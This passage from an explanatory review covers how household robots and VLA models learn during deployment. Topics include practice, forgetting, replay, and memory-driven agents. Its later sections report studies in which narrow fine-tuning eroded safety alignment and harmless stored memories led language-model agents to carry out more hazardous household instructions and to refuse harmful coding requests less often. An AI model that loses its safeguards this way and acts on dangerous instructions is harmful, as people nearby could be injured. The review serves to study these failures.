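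After three hours of this, SOP's best version succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts at restocking groceries, 96 per cent at folding laundry and 98 per cent at assembling boxes. This version learned by imitating people who took over when a robot was about to fail, much as Tau's operators do. Its throughput figures exclude the time people spent resetting scenes, so they overstate how much the robots would do in a normal working hour.

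Practice improved the policy much more than further demonstrations did. For a policy pretrained on half the usual data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success at restocking from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1 to 80 per cent. Up to four robots practised at once in these tests, so the three hours may have been as many as 12 robot-hours, still far less than 80. Practice probably helped more because, like DAgger, it recorded the states that the policy's own errors led to.

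The figures in *SOP* suggest that adding robots speeds up learning by less than the near-linear amount the paper describes. One robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80 per cent success and four robots took 71.7, so the four were 2.4 times as fast but used about 65 per cent more robot time in total. After three hours, the four robots had reached 92.5 per cent success, compared with 80.5 per cent for one.

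Learning while Deploying ran its robots for about four hours, or 60 robot-hours in total. Four robots restocked groceries, and four groups of three made tea, juice and cocktails and packed shoes. The training method calculates how to change a movement slightly to raise the predicted chance of success, then adjusts the policy in that direction. It does not label actions as better or worse. While the fleet was working, training changed only the part of the network that produces movements, not the part that interprets images and instructions.

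The reported average of 95 per cent combines two measures. For groceries, the measure is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the four long tasks, it is an average score per step, where a step counts 1 if it goes well, 0.5 if it needs one retry or has a minor flaw, and 0 if it fails. The long tasks averaged 0.91, up from 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. In a task with six steps, a score of 0.91 means losing 6 × 0.09 = 0.54 points per attempt. The robot could have needed one retry in nearly every attempt or failed a step outright in about half of them, and the average doesn't show which.

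It is not yet clear which training method is best. In the *SOP* tests, imitating human corrections beat RECAP, with the largest gap on groceries. On the long tasks in *Learning while Deploying*, RECAP scored 0.77, the imitation method 0.73 and the new method 0.91. The AgiBot researchers adapted RECAP to train one policy on several tasks, so neither result is a test of Physical Intelligence's own system, though *SOP* reports that this change made little difference on two restocking tasks.

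### What failed attempts add

A failed attempt usually contains many good actions. A robot that drops a glass at the cupboard has already found the glass, gripped it and carried it across the kitchen. RECAP therefore labels each action separately. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two movement generators on top of the same image and language network, one on successful attempts and one on failures. As the robot refines random numbers into a movement, the failure generator pushes the result away from movements that tend to go wrong. The strength of the push depends on how much the two generators' predictions differ.

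The failures come from the policy's own attempts, so nobody has to predict how it might go wrong. A motion planner, a program that calculates a path to a goal, can also take over from the point of failure and turn a failed attempt into an example of recovery. Zheng and colleagues report higher success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the practice into simulation. When a physical robot arm fails, a vision-language model searches the recording for the first mistake and its cause. It identified both correctly in 69 of the 80 failed attempts checked. Software then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and runs the old policy there. If that policy succeeds more than 70 per cent of the time, the simulated scene has not reproduced the difficulty, so the software repeats the diagnosis and reconstruction.

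Once the simulated scene is hard enough, the software varies whatever contributed to the failure, such as the angle of a drawer. It adapts movements from earlier successes to these new scenes and trains the policy on the adapted movements and the original demonstrations. It then trains the policy further with reinforcement learning in 256 simulated scenes at once, after which the physical arm runs the new policy.

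Yu and colleagues started from a version of π0.5 that had been trained further on demonstrations of four tabletop tasks. Each row below covers 80 attempts on the physical arm for each kind of condition, 20 per task. The people who judged success did not know which policy they were watching.

| Successes in 80 attempts | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 50 | 21 |
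| Plus one hour of new human demonstrations | 73 | 57 |
| F4R | 75 | 72 |

In the unfamiliar conditions, objects stood at angles that the original demonstrations had not covered. With the drawer at such an angle, the starting policy never succeeded in putting a block inside and closing it, while F4R's policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. The new human demonstrations also targeted the known failures, so the comparison is fairly demanding.

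Most of the gain came from the simulated examples of success. Training on these examples alone reached 83.75 per cent in unfamiliar conditions, while reinforcement learning alone reached only 32.5 per cent, because the old policy rarely succeeded in the difficult scenes and so rarely received a reward. Failures were therefore useful mainly because the software used them to choose which successes to add.

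### When an update makes a robot worse

In another test, Yu and colleagues took two tasks through two cycles of F4R. After the first cycle, success at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60 to 50 per cent. After the second it rose to 90 per cent. With 20 attempts per task, the standard in their physical tests, the results would be:

| Successes in 20 attempts | Before | After first cycle | After second cycle |
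|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on coaster | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| Fruit in basket | 13 | 20 | 19 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that the first update may have exposed or introduced failures that its training data did not cover. The policy may also have lost older skills, as often happens with new training. But a fall from 12 to 10 successes is too small to show that the policy got worse. Two equally good policies, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, would differ by at least two successes in more than 60 per cent of such comparisons. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 60 to 50 per cent, the researchers would need nearly 400 attempts with each policy.

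The rise from 10 to 18 is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The rise from 13 to 20 with the fruit is also much harder to attribute to chance, but the drop from 20 to 19 is too small to mean anything. The cup's overall improvement from 12 to 18 is only fairly convincing, because chance would produce a gap that large about 6.5 per cent of the time. So the test shows that the second cycle helped with the cup, but not whether the first did any harm.

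Success rates did not drop in a separate test with three cycles. They rose from 30 to 80, 90 and then 95 per cent for stacking bowls, and from 40 to 100 per cent for picking fruit, where they stayed. Two tasks are too few to show that harmful updates are rare.

An average success rate can hide a loss of this kind. Across the cup and fruit tasks, average success rose from 62.5 to 75 per cent after the first cycle, so a manufacturer that checked only the average would have released the update. A household that mostly wanted its cups on coasters might have preferred the old policy. An update gate, a test that a new policy must pass before robots may use it, would have to check each task separately, with many more than 20 attempts.

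After RECAP's first round of training on boxes, which used 960 attempts, the success rate rose but throughput fell. The robot must have been taking longer over each box, which a manufacturer that looked only at the success rate would have missed. The second round then doubled throughput.

### Practice in one place and work in another

Learning during deployment corrects some of the failures caused by distribution shift. After practice, robots succeeded with angles, objects and starting positions that they had failed with before. But practice also adds those conditions to the training distribution, so testing the robots in them again doesn't show how well they handle unfamiliar conditions.

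Amin and colleagues collected the practice data for each job in the setting where they later tested the policy. That makes sense for a robot that will always work at the same espresso machine. They also report that a robot folded laundry it hadn't seen before, in a new home, for more than two hours without interruption. This is encouraging, but a single demonstration doesn't show how much the practice helped there.

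The grocery test in *SOP* used 40 objects from a pool of more than 500 used in the policy's pretraining. A typical practice session included about 70 per cent of the 40, so the final success rate covers both practised objects and objects the robot had seen only in pretraining. Wang and colleagues varied the objects, shelves and shop layouts, but aimed to measure improvement within the same tasks. F4R's unfamiliar conditions were absent from the original demonstrations, but its own training concentrated on failures in such conditions.

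How well a robot handles situations it hasn't practised probably still depends heavily on its pretraining. The SOP researchers started with policies pretrained on an eighth, half or all of their data. Practice improved all three, but the policies with more pretraining performed better at the end. The researchers conclude that practice mainly refines what a policy has already learned.

Pooling experience from many homes might extend the benefit to new ones, much as demonstrations in several layouts helped the robot arm tested by Chen and colleagues. The main results from RECAP, SOP, Learning while Deploying and F4R do not test this. A manufacturer could test it by letting its robots practise in 20 homes, then comparing the old and new policies in ten others. If the new policy did better only in the first 20, families elsewhere would gain little from the update until their own robots had practised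 too.

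## What new training does to old skills and safeguards

Training a robot for one household job can make it worse at another. This loss of earlier skills as a network learns new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. Yu and colleagues saw a small drop in their cup test that could have been due to chance, but experiments with longer series of tasks have produced losses far too large to be explained that way. Robots may lose safeguards in the same way, such as stopping when a toddler reaches into the dishwasher. A robot seldom has to do this, so few people would notice if it no longer stopped.

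### How skills interfere

The same weights help to produce every movement, so a change made for one job can affect all the others. Suppose the kitchen robot sets its grip force, in newtons, with only two weights:

force = w₁ · round + w₂ · heavy

Each feature is 1 if the object has it and 0 if not. A glass is round and light and needs 2 newtons, so the robot has learned w₁ = 2. It has never handled anything heavy, so w₂ = 0. Engineers now train it only on the stoneware bowl, which is round and heavy and needs 6 newtons. Both features are 1 for the bowl, so training raises both weights by the same amount, to w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2. The robot now grips the bowl correctly, but it squeezes a glass with 4 newtons, twice the force needed.

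The weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 4 would have suited both objects, but training on recordings of the bowl alone does not favour them over other weights that suit the bowl. In experience replay, engineers mix stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. If the mixture includes a few recordings of the glass, any rise in w₁ above 2 causes an error on those recordings, so training moves towards the weights that suit both objects.

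In a large network, a small training step on a new task changes the error on an old one by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

where η is the step size and each gradient ∇L points in the direction in which that task's error rises fastest. If the gradients point in similar directions, the step helps both tasks. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the old task worse.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is designed to prevent forgetting without storing old data. It penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, it would hold w₁ near 2 and leave w₂ free to rise.

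### Physical tasks in sequence

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught π0.5 ten tasks on a pair of robot arms, five needing one arm and five needing both. Within each group, they trained the whole network on one task at a time, starting each task with the weights left by the previous one. They scored attempts from 0 to 100, with partial credit for steps such as reaching or gripping an object. The table gives the scores on the one-armed tasks at the end of training.

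| Final score | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| In sequence, no replay | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| In sequence, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |
| All five tasks at once | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |

Backward transfer is the average change in the score on earlier tasks between the moment the robot has just learned them and the end of training. For K tasks, with c(j, k) the score on task j after training on task k,

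BWT = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ [c(j, K) − c(j, j)]

where the sum covers the K − 1 earlier tasks. A negative value means forgetting. Without replay, the four earlier tasks ended at 20, 0, 20 and 32, a mean of 18. Backward transfer was −81, so their mean score when just learned must have been 18 + 81 = 99. The robot had learned each task almost perfectly and then lost about four-fifths of its score.

Even a mean of 18 may overstate what the robot could still do, because the scoring gave partial credit. Lining up with the button and coming within 3 centimetres of it earned two of the three points, so the robot could average 20 without ever pressing the button.

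With replay, backward transfer was +1.5, meaning that performance on the earlier tasks had improved slightly. The two-armed tasks showed a similar pattern: backward transfer was −68.6 without replay and +1.9 with it. Replay also worked better than training on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between tasks learned at the same time. In the one-armed group, however, nearly all of the difference comes from the button task.

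### Resistance that depends on replay

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. The researchers trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on groups of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, one task at a time. They kept 1,000 time steps from each old task, about a fifth of the recordings, and drew half of the training examples from this saved data. Averaged over four groups, π0 gained about 2 points on earlier tasks and GR00T lost about 3, while three small policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25.

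The two VLAs resisted forgetting only with replay. When Liu and colleagues trained them on two of the groups without old data, both forgot most of what they had learned. In *RIFAR*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same with Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future camera images along with its actions. They first trained it on six LIBERO tasks together, then on four more one at a time.

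| Points lost on earlier tasks (negative = gain) | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 (Liu and colleagues) | 56 to 70 | −7 to −1 |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.5 (Liu and colleagues) | 75 to 76 | 0 to 8 |
| Simulation, Cosmos Policy (Lin and colleagues) | 84 to 99 | 2 to 5 |
| Physical robot, π0.5, one arm (Zhu and colleagues) | 81 | −1.5 |
| Physical robot, π0.5, two arms (Zhu and colleagues) | 69 | −1.9 |

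The figures are only roughly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues measured the loss after the last task, while Liu and colleagues averaged it over all the later stages. Even so, the two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues write that VLAs forget more on physical data than simulated benchmarks had indicated, but without replay the two studies found losses of similar size.

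EWC hardly helped in simulation, where π0 still lost 54 to 61 points and GR00T lost 73 to 77. Freezing most of the network did not prevent forgetting either. Liu and colleagues trained only the part of GR00T that produces movements, and GR00T still forgot at least as much as π0.

### How much old data is enough

In the physical tests, the robot could retain its old skills with surprisingly few stored demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues limited the total size of the store, so each task's share shrank as tasks accumulated. In their standard setting, 25 of the original 500 demonstrations of each one-armed task remained by the time the robot learned its fifth task. With a store a tenth as large, only two of each remained, and backward transfer (the effect of new learning on earlier tasks) was still about zero. With one demonstration of each task, the robot lost 9 points.

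The simulated policies needed more stored data. With 100 stored time steps per task, about 2 per cent of the recordings, π0 lost an average of 12 points across three groups of tasks and GR00T lost 18. In the fourth and most varied group, π0 lost 23 points and GR00T lost 53. A home is likely to be more varied than any of these groups, so relying on the smallest stores that worked in the laboratory would be risky.

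How often training uses the stored examples also matters. When Zhu and colleagues drew 5 per cent of training batches from old tasks, the robot lost 21 points. At 20 per cent it lost nothing. At 50 per cent backward transfer rose to +8.7, but the robot learned new tasks less well. High backward transfer can be misleading, because a task the robot first learned badly has more room to improve later.

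Zhu and colleagues also ran all ten tasks in one sequence, alternating between one-armed and two-armed work, but they report results only with replay. At first the two-armed skills deteriorated badly each time the robot trained on a one-armed task. The second arm is idle in those recordings, so the network learned to suppress its commands to that arm. The researchers then raised the share of replay to 30 per cent and drew two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones, which reduced the average loss to 2.7 points. A household robot that spent months on one-handed chores might need similar protection for its two-handed skills.

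Replay requires a company to keep old recordings, which may conflict with its customers' privacy. Tau, for example, cannot replay footage once a customer has had it deleted. Lin and colleagues store less by keeping only the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations per task, though in a home these would still include images of someone's kitchen. Their model generates the rest of each sequence, and a second network rejects sequences in which the generated actions and images do not match. In a simulator, 44 per cent of the unfiltered sequences succeeded, compared with 77 per cent of those that passed the filter. The policy lost 2 to 8 points with this method.

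In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) leave the policy unchanged and train a small module that selects the random numbers the policy turns into a movement. The module also forgets, and the combined system lost 30.8 points on old tasks after learning new ones in simulation. When the module practised on attempts at the old tasks imagined by a world model, the system gained 1.6 points on them instead. The researchers still had to store starting images for each old task.

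### Forgotten skills can leave traces

A robot that fails at an old task may still retain part of the skill. Liu and colleagues trained π0 on one task and then another, then used the resulting image and language network in further training on the first task. The policy regained its best performance in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps, whereas a small policy trained from scratch needed 33 to 187 per cent.

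Some of this speed may come from general practice, since the network had also seen more of LIBERO by then. The retraining also used all of the task's original demonstrations, which a company may no longer have. The result is discouraging for a family whose evenings were recorded as training data, because some of what the robot learned from them may remain in its weights even if it stops behaving as it did in the recordings.

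### Disputes over the low figures

Zhu and colleagues argue that the simulated results may be inflated because developers often include standard benchmarks in a VLA's pretraining data. A skill that appears to be retained could then be one the network had already memorised. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained a version of π0 that started from a network pretrained only on images and text. With 1,000 stored time steps per task, it lost just 1.6 points on average, so overlap in the robot data cannot explain the low losses with a large store. With only ten stored time steps, the version pretrained on robot data forgot less, so overlap might matter there.

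A second objection concerns normalisation, which rescales commands to roughly −1 to 1 before training. If the wrist turns up to 20 degrees either way in the first task, a 10-degree turn is stored as 0.5. If a later task turns the wrist up to 40 degrees either way and the engineers update the scale, an output of 0.5 now produces a 20-degree turn. An old movement can therefore go wrong even though the network's output has not changed.

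According to Zhu and colleagues, some simulated studies avoid this by calculating the scale from all the tasks before training begins. A company cannot do that, because it does not yet have data from future tasks. In tests by Zhu's team, keeping the scale from the first task worked best of three options. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, points out that the first task may not include all the movements needed later. The researchers therefore set a fixed scale from eight varied calibration movements recorded beforehand, and report that it gave the best results in all four of their physical task sequences. Every method they compared used replay, so a good scale may support replay without being able to replace it.

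The third dispute is over whether reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained VLAs on simulated tasks in sequence without replaying old data. Their method was on-policy, meaning that the network learned only from attempts by its current version. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

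W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA's matrices B and A might have 8,000 numbers each, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the policies lost 0.3 and 1.0 points on earlier tasks, and on a third they gained 2.4. Hu and colleagues report that removing any one of the large pretrained model, LoRA or on-policy learning significantly increased forgetting. This is consistent with the heavy forgetting that Liu and colleagues found in π0, since they used LoRA for most of the model but trained it by imitation instead of on-policy learning.

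However, the policies in this study had less to learn. Before training, they already succeeded in 57, 56 and 83 per cent of attempts at the three groups of tasks. Improving a skill that partly works probably requires smaller changes to the weights than learning a new movement from demonstrations. Settling the question would require teaching a physical robot the same unfamiliar tasks by both methods, starting from the same weights.

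Companies can also avoid training in sequence by returning to the pretrained network each time and training it on all the data, as RECAP does. This requires more computing and a growing archive of recordings.

### Rare safeguards and average success

Average success can rise while a safeguard disappears. Suppose someone reaches into the robot's workspace in one job out of 1,000. Before an update, the robot succeeds at 80 per cent of ordinary jobs and stops in 95 per cent of these emergencies. After it, the figures are 90 and 10 per cent. If stopping in an emergency counts as success, the overall rates are

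before: 0.999 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.800

after: 0.999 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 0.10 ≈ 0.899

The average has improved by almost 10 percentage points, although the robot now stops for hardly anyone.

Random replay offers little protection for safeguards that appear in only a few demonstrations. Suppose 5 of 500 demonstrations show the robot stopping for a person. A random selection of 25 has a 77 per cent chance of including none of them, and a selection of two has a 98 per cent chance. Selections of these sizes preserved ordinary skills in tests by Zhu and colleagues, but they did not test safeguards.

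Research on reinforcement learning suggests that preserving skills and preserving safety are separate problems. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compares methods that limit dangerous actions with methods that limit forgetting. The safety methods led to more forgetting, while those designed only to limit forgetting often compromised safety. A variant of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) designed to preserve "safe" weights earned the highest final reward but committed more safety violations. Another variant, Safe EWC, had the lowest safety cost and the second-lowest forgetting, but earned less reward. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) also reports more forgetting with a safety method than with EWC.

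### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied this in Gemma3-4B, a model that answers questions about images and text. They trained it for one pass on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with questions and racist answers. Then they asked it 250 ordinary questions about unrelated images and 150 unrelated text-only questions.

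Gulati and Raval had another AI model score the answers from 0 for harmless to 100 for severely harmful. They kept the worst of three answers to each question, so the scores describe what the tested model may do on a bad attempt. Its average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on the image questions and reached 41.2 on text alone. With a much smaller LoRA correction, the image score was 39.1 but the text score stayed at 1.2, so a safety test that used only text would have missed the harmful answers to image questions.

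Mixing harmful examples with harmless ones did not prevent the damage. With 10 per cent harmful data, the image score was again 39.1. The paper gives the same score and margin of error for the smaller correction, so one of the two may be a mistake. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Adjusting the network's internal signals as it answered lowered it to 50.4 at best.

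This experiment used deliberately harmful data, one model and one round of training, so it does not show that learning a harmless task, such as folding towels, makes a model dangerous. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tested harmless training data, though on text models. It trained three models on harmless requests, reworded so that a safe model tended to refuse them, paired with their original harmless answers. The models then complied more often with harmful requests, but only when the initial tendency to refuse was strong enough and the models could not resolve the mismatch with a superficial shortcut.

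A household robot could face a similar problem. If the family keeps correcting it for stopping when the cat walks past, each correction is reasonable, but training on them might also make the robot less likely to stop for the toddler. This is speculation, as we know of no equivalent result on a physical robot, and Gulati and Raval leave tests on embodied agents to future work. The risk is plausible because many VLAs start from models like Gemma3-4B, but we can't tell from harmful text answers how a robot's arm would move.

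### When a network stops learning

Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things. A robot with this problem might still stack bowls perfectly but need far more demonstrations than before to learn where a new family keeps its pans.

Methods that protect old skills can also hinder new learning, because they restrict changes to the weights. In one group of tasks tested by Hu and colleagues, final success averaged 66 per cent with EWC and 81 per cent with unprotected training. The unprotected policies had hardly forgotten anything, so the restriction brought no benefit. Engineers can relax such a restriction, but restoring a network that has itself lost the ability to learn is harder.

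*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn, tended to appear after long training on changing data. It also warns that eight tasks may be too few to show when the decline begins. The robot studies used five or ten tasks, so their good results do not rule out plasticity loss after hundreds of updates. Retraining from the pretrained network each time should avoid the problem, because no single network goes through the whole series of updates.

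### Habits a robot should lose

Some forgetting is useful when the home changes. Suppose the family moves its glasses to a cupboard one metre to the left of the old one. The new demonstrations end at the new cupboard, but 20 per cent of the training examples are replays that end at the old one. If nothing in the image or instruction distinguishes the two cases, a policy trained to minimise squared error will aim for the average, 20 centimetres to the right of the new cupboard. A policy that learns the whole range of recorded movements would go to the old cupboard about one time in five. More replay would make either error worse.

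Changes in the robot's body cause the same conflict. Once its fingertips have worn smooth, training on old recordings gives it a grip that is too weak. But the old grip will be right again if a technician fits new rubber, so deleting those recordings could also be a mistake. The policy needs information about the fingertips' condition, such as measured slip or the date they were last replaced.

Backward transfer cannot distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. It would count it as forgetting if the robot stopped using the old cupboard, just as it would if the robot could no longer carry a glass. Someone therefore has to decide before each update which old recordings still describe the home and the robot. Examples of stopping for a toddler should stay in the store even when examples of using the old cupboard are removed.

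## How stored memories change behaviour without retraining

Notes from old experience, stored in a robot's experience memory, can also influence it without further training. The weights stay the same, so the robot cannot lose a skill through catastrophic forgetting, but its decisions can change from one chore to the next without an update from the manufacturer. In simulated homes, adding lessons from harmless chores to the memory made language models carry out more of the dangerous instructions they received.

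### From a finished task to a stored lesson

Qu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatist Robot*, ran the whole cycle on a physical robot with four legs and an arm. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, chose among ready-made skills for picking, placing and pushing. In one task the robot had to put an apple on a plate, but a container was in the way and the first grasp failed. The model compared camera images from before and after the attempt, detected the failure and proposed pushing the container aside. The next grasp worked. The model then summarised the episode as a lesson, which the software stored with a description of the task and scene.

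When a new task arrives, the software turns its description into a list of numbers *u* and compares it with the list *v* for each stored description:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It adds the lessons with the highest scores to the model's input, so the memory text differs from task to task.

With 100 stored lessons, the robot succeeded at the first attempt in 80 per cent of trials across 12 tasks, eight of them new. A comparison system without this memory succeeded in 22 per cent, but the two systems may differ in more than memory. Qu and colleagues isolated the effect of memory better in a second test, which checked only the first action that the model planned. That action was right 89 per cent of the time with the most similar lessons and 74 per cent with all 100. With five lessons picked at random, it was right only 17 per cent of the time on unseen tasks.

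Choosing the right lessons therefore matters. Suppose the kitchen robot's software adds the three highest-scoring lessons to each task. For "put the glasses away", three lessons about glasses score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77, while "stop if the toddler reaches into the dishwasher" scores 0.61. The toddler lesson is still in the store, but the model does not receive it.

In the physical trials, 19 of 91 first attempts failed. Four of these failed because the software did not find the relevant lesson. Another seven failed because of faulty reasoning, most notably when the model received a useful lesson and dismissed it. A safeguard stored only as a lesson could fail in either way.

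The store can also contain mistakes. The robot saved a lesson only after the model classified the task as complete, but in 3 of 60 picking attempts the model classified a failure as a success. A lesson from a failed attempt could therefore enter the memory as advice.

### A humanoid that remembers a kitchen

Some memories record where things are instead of how to do a job. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a Unitree G1 humanoid this kind of memory in *HomeBody*. OpenAI's GPT Astra directed the robot using a small library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The researchers first told the robot to explore a kitchen it had never seen. Astra chose the viewpoints, and the software saved images, laser scans and the robot's positions. Astra then used this data to build a simulated copy of the room.

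A person later asked the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, but the saved images showed which one, so the robot opened it, took out the medicine and handed it over. Nobody had trained the model or the skills for this kitchen. Without those images, the same model would have had to search for the medicine.

HomeBody demonstrates a useful ability and is not evidence of harm. An outdated image would usually send the robot to the wrong drawer, though with medicines that could be serious. A lesson about how to act can affect more of the robot's behaviour, because software can apply it to many tasks, including some for which it is wrong.

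### Lessons that no longer apply

In *PhysMem*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory on a simulated task. An arm had to insert bricks in the right order, because a brick placed too early blocked the others. The planner was Gemini 3 Flash, with fixed weights.

| Success at inserting bricks (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 83 | 53 | 28 |
| Raw records of similar attempts | 48 | 23 | 8 |
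| Written reflections on past attempts | 86 | 61 | 31 |
| Rules tested before use | 89 | 76 | 39 |

The planner performed much worse with raw records than with no memory. Li and colleagues say this is because situations never repeat exactly, so a record of one arrangement misleads the planner about another.

One method groups the stored records and prompts a model to propose rules from them, such as "avoid X when Y". The software then checks each proposed rule against further attempts. It adopts a rule once the rule's confidence score reaches 0.8 and at least three attempts support it, and discards a rule if the score falls too low and at least two attempts contradict it.

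Even tested rules can become outdated. After a physical robot arm had learned rules for pushing a football past obstacles, Li and colleagues replaced the ball with types that rolled differently. With the old rules alone, the arm succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, the same as with no rules. When it could also revise its rules, it succeeded in 4 of 10. Rules about stacking stones transferred better, with 8 successes in 10 on new stones, compared with 4 without rules. With ten attempts per condition, chance could explain either improvement. The difference between the two tasks is still plausible, because a new ball changes the physics that the rules describe. Similarly, "hold glasses lightly" would become bad advice once the kitchen robot's fingertips had worn smooth.

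### Harmless memories and harmful instructions

These experiments measured whether memory helps a robot finish its tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether it also changes what an agent refuses to do. They took 269 harmless tasks and 269 hazardous ones from SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tests. Seven language models built memories from the harmless tasks only. The models then received the hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on.

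The models answered with written plans, and GPT-4o judged whether each plan carried out the harmful instruction. In the offline version, software extracted reusable procedures from the harmless tasks beforehand and then left the memory unchanged. In the online version, it added new lessons after each task. The last column of the table shows a control in which longer instructions replaced the memories.

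| Harmful instructions carried out (%) | No memory | Offline memory | Online memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

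With offline memory, GPT-4o carried out about 78 of the 269 harmful instructions instead of 57. The average rise across the seven models was 7.7 percentage points. Qwen3-235B carried out only nine more instructions, which would mean little by itself, but all seven models carried out more. Without any memory, the models already carried out between 16 and 30 per cent of the instructions, so the memories made an existing problem worse.

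With online memory, the rate rose early and stayed high. None of the models returned to its starting level as more harmless lessons accumulated.

### What the memories added

Memories make the input longer, and language models sometimes perform worse with long inputs. To test whether length explained the results, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and had GPT-4o lengthen the general instructions by the same average amount, without adding any lessons. Across the five models in this test, the average rate was 23.3 per cent without memory, 29.9 per cent with online memory and 22.7 per cent with the longer instructions. Length therefore does not explain the overall rise, although for GPT-4o the longer instructions produced about a third of the rise.

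The control gives weaker evidence about which part of the memory text matters. In examples Zhao and colleagues print, the memories come with a request to discuss whether to use each one "and then take action". If the control left out that request, some of the effect could come from the request instead of the lessons. A stricter control would keep the request and replace the lessons with irrelevant ones in the same format.

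Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to what the memories contain. Lessons from harmless tasks describe how to complete a task but seldom when to refuse one. In one case, the model was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its memories contained advice to activate key components and break a task into smaller steps, but nothing about candles or fire. The model cited these memories as relevant and planned to find the candle, pick it up, light it and put it in the cabinet.

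People then examined cases where a memory had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. In most household cases, the main cause was advice to act, either in general or in a way that was dangerous only in that setting. But in 18 to 39 per cent, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the model produce a plan in the correct format. In those cases, the model had seemed safe because it could not write a usable plan. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence, although the resulting plans are still unsafe.

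In household tests with Qwen3-14B, adding seven or nine lessons from memory to each task led to more unsafe plans than adding one or three, even though each lesson was harmless by itself.

### Memories of refusing

If the memories mostly teach a model to act, adding memories of refusals should make it safer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding memories from 50 hazardous tasks to those from harmless ones. The agent became less safe when the added memories showed it carrying out the hazardous tasks. Memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused some of them. In the household tests, a mixture of both kinds of memory gave results in between. A robot with many refusals in its memory might, for example, decline to put a lit candle in a cupboard but also decline to light the candles on a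 birthday cake.

A memory could instead store more precise advice about hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a planner that keeps an entry for each safety rule, with guidance on how and when to deal with the hazard. Timing matters because turning off the stove too early spoils the meal, and waiting too long leaves a fire risk. The software tests its guidance and checks the outcome before revising the memory.

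### Misevolution and its four pathways

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to describe what happens when an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended results that are undesirable or harmful. Memory is one of four pathways in the experiments, which all used language models or software agents instead of robots.

| Pathway | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
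| Model | The weights | Safety fell after training on self-generated tasks |
| Memory | Stored experience | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4% |
| Tools | Programs that the agent writes or downloads | Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of tests |
| Workflow | The steps that produce an answer | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6% |

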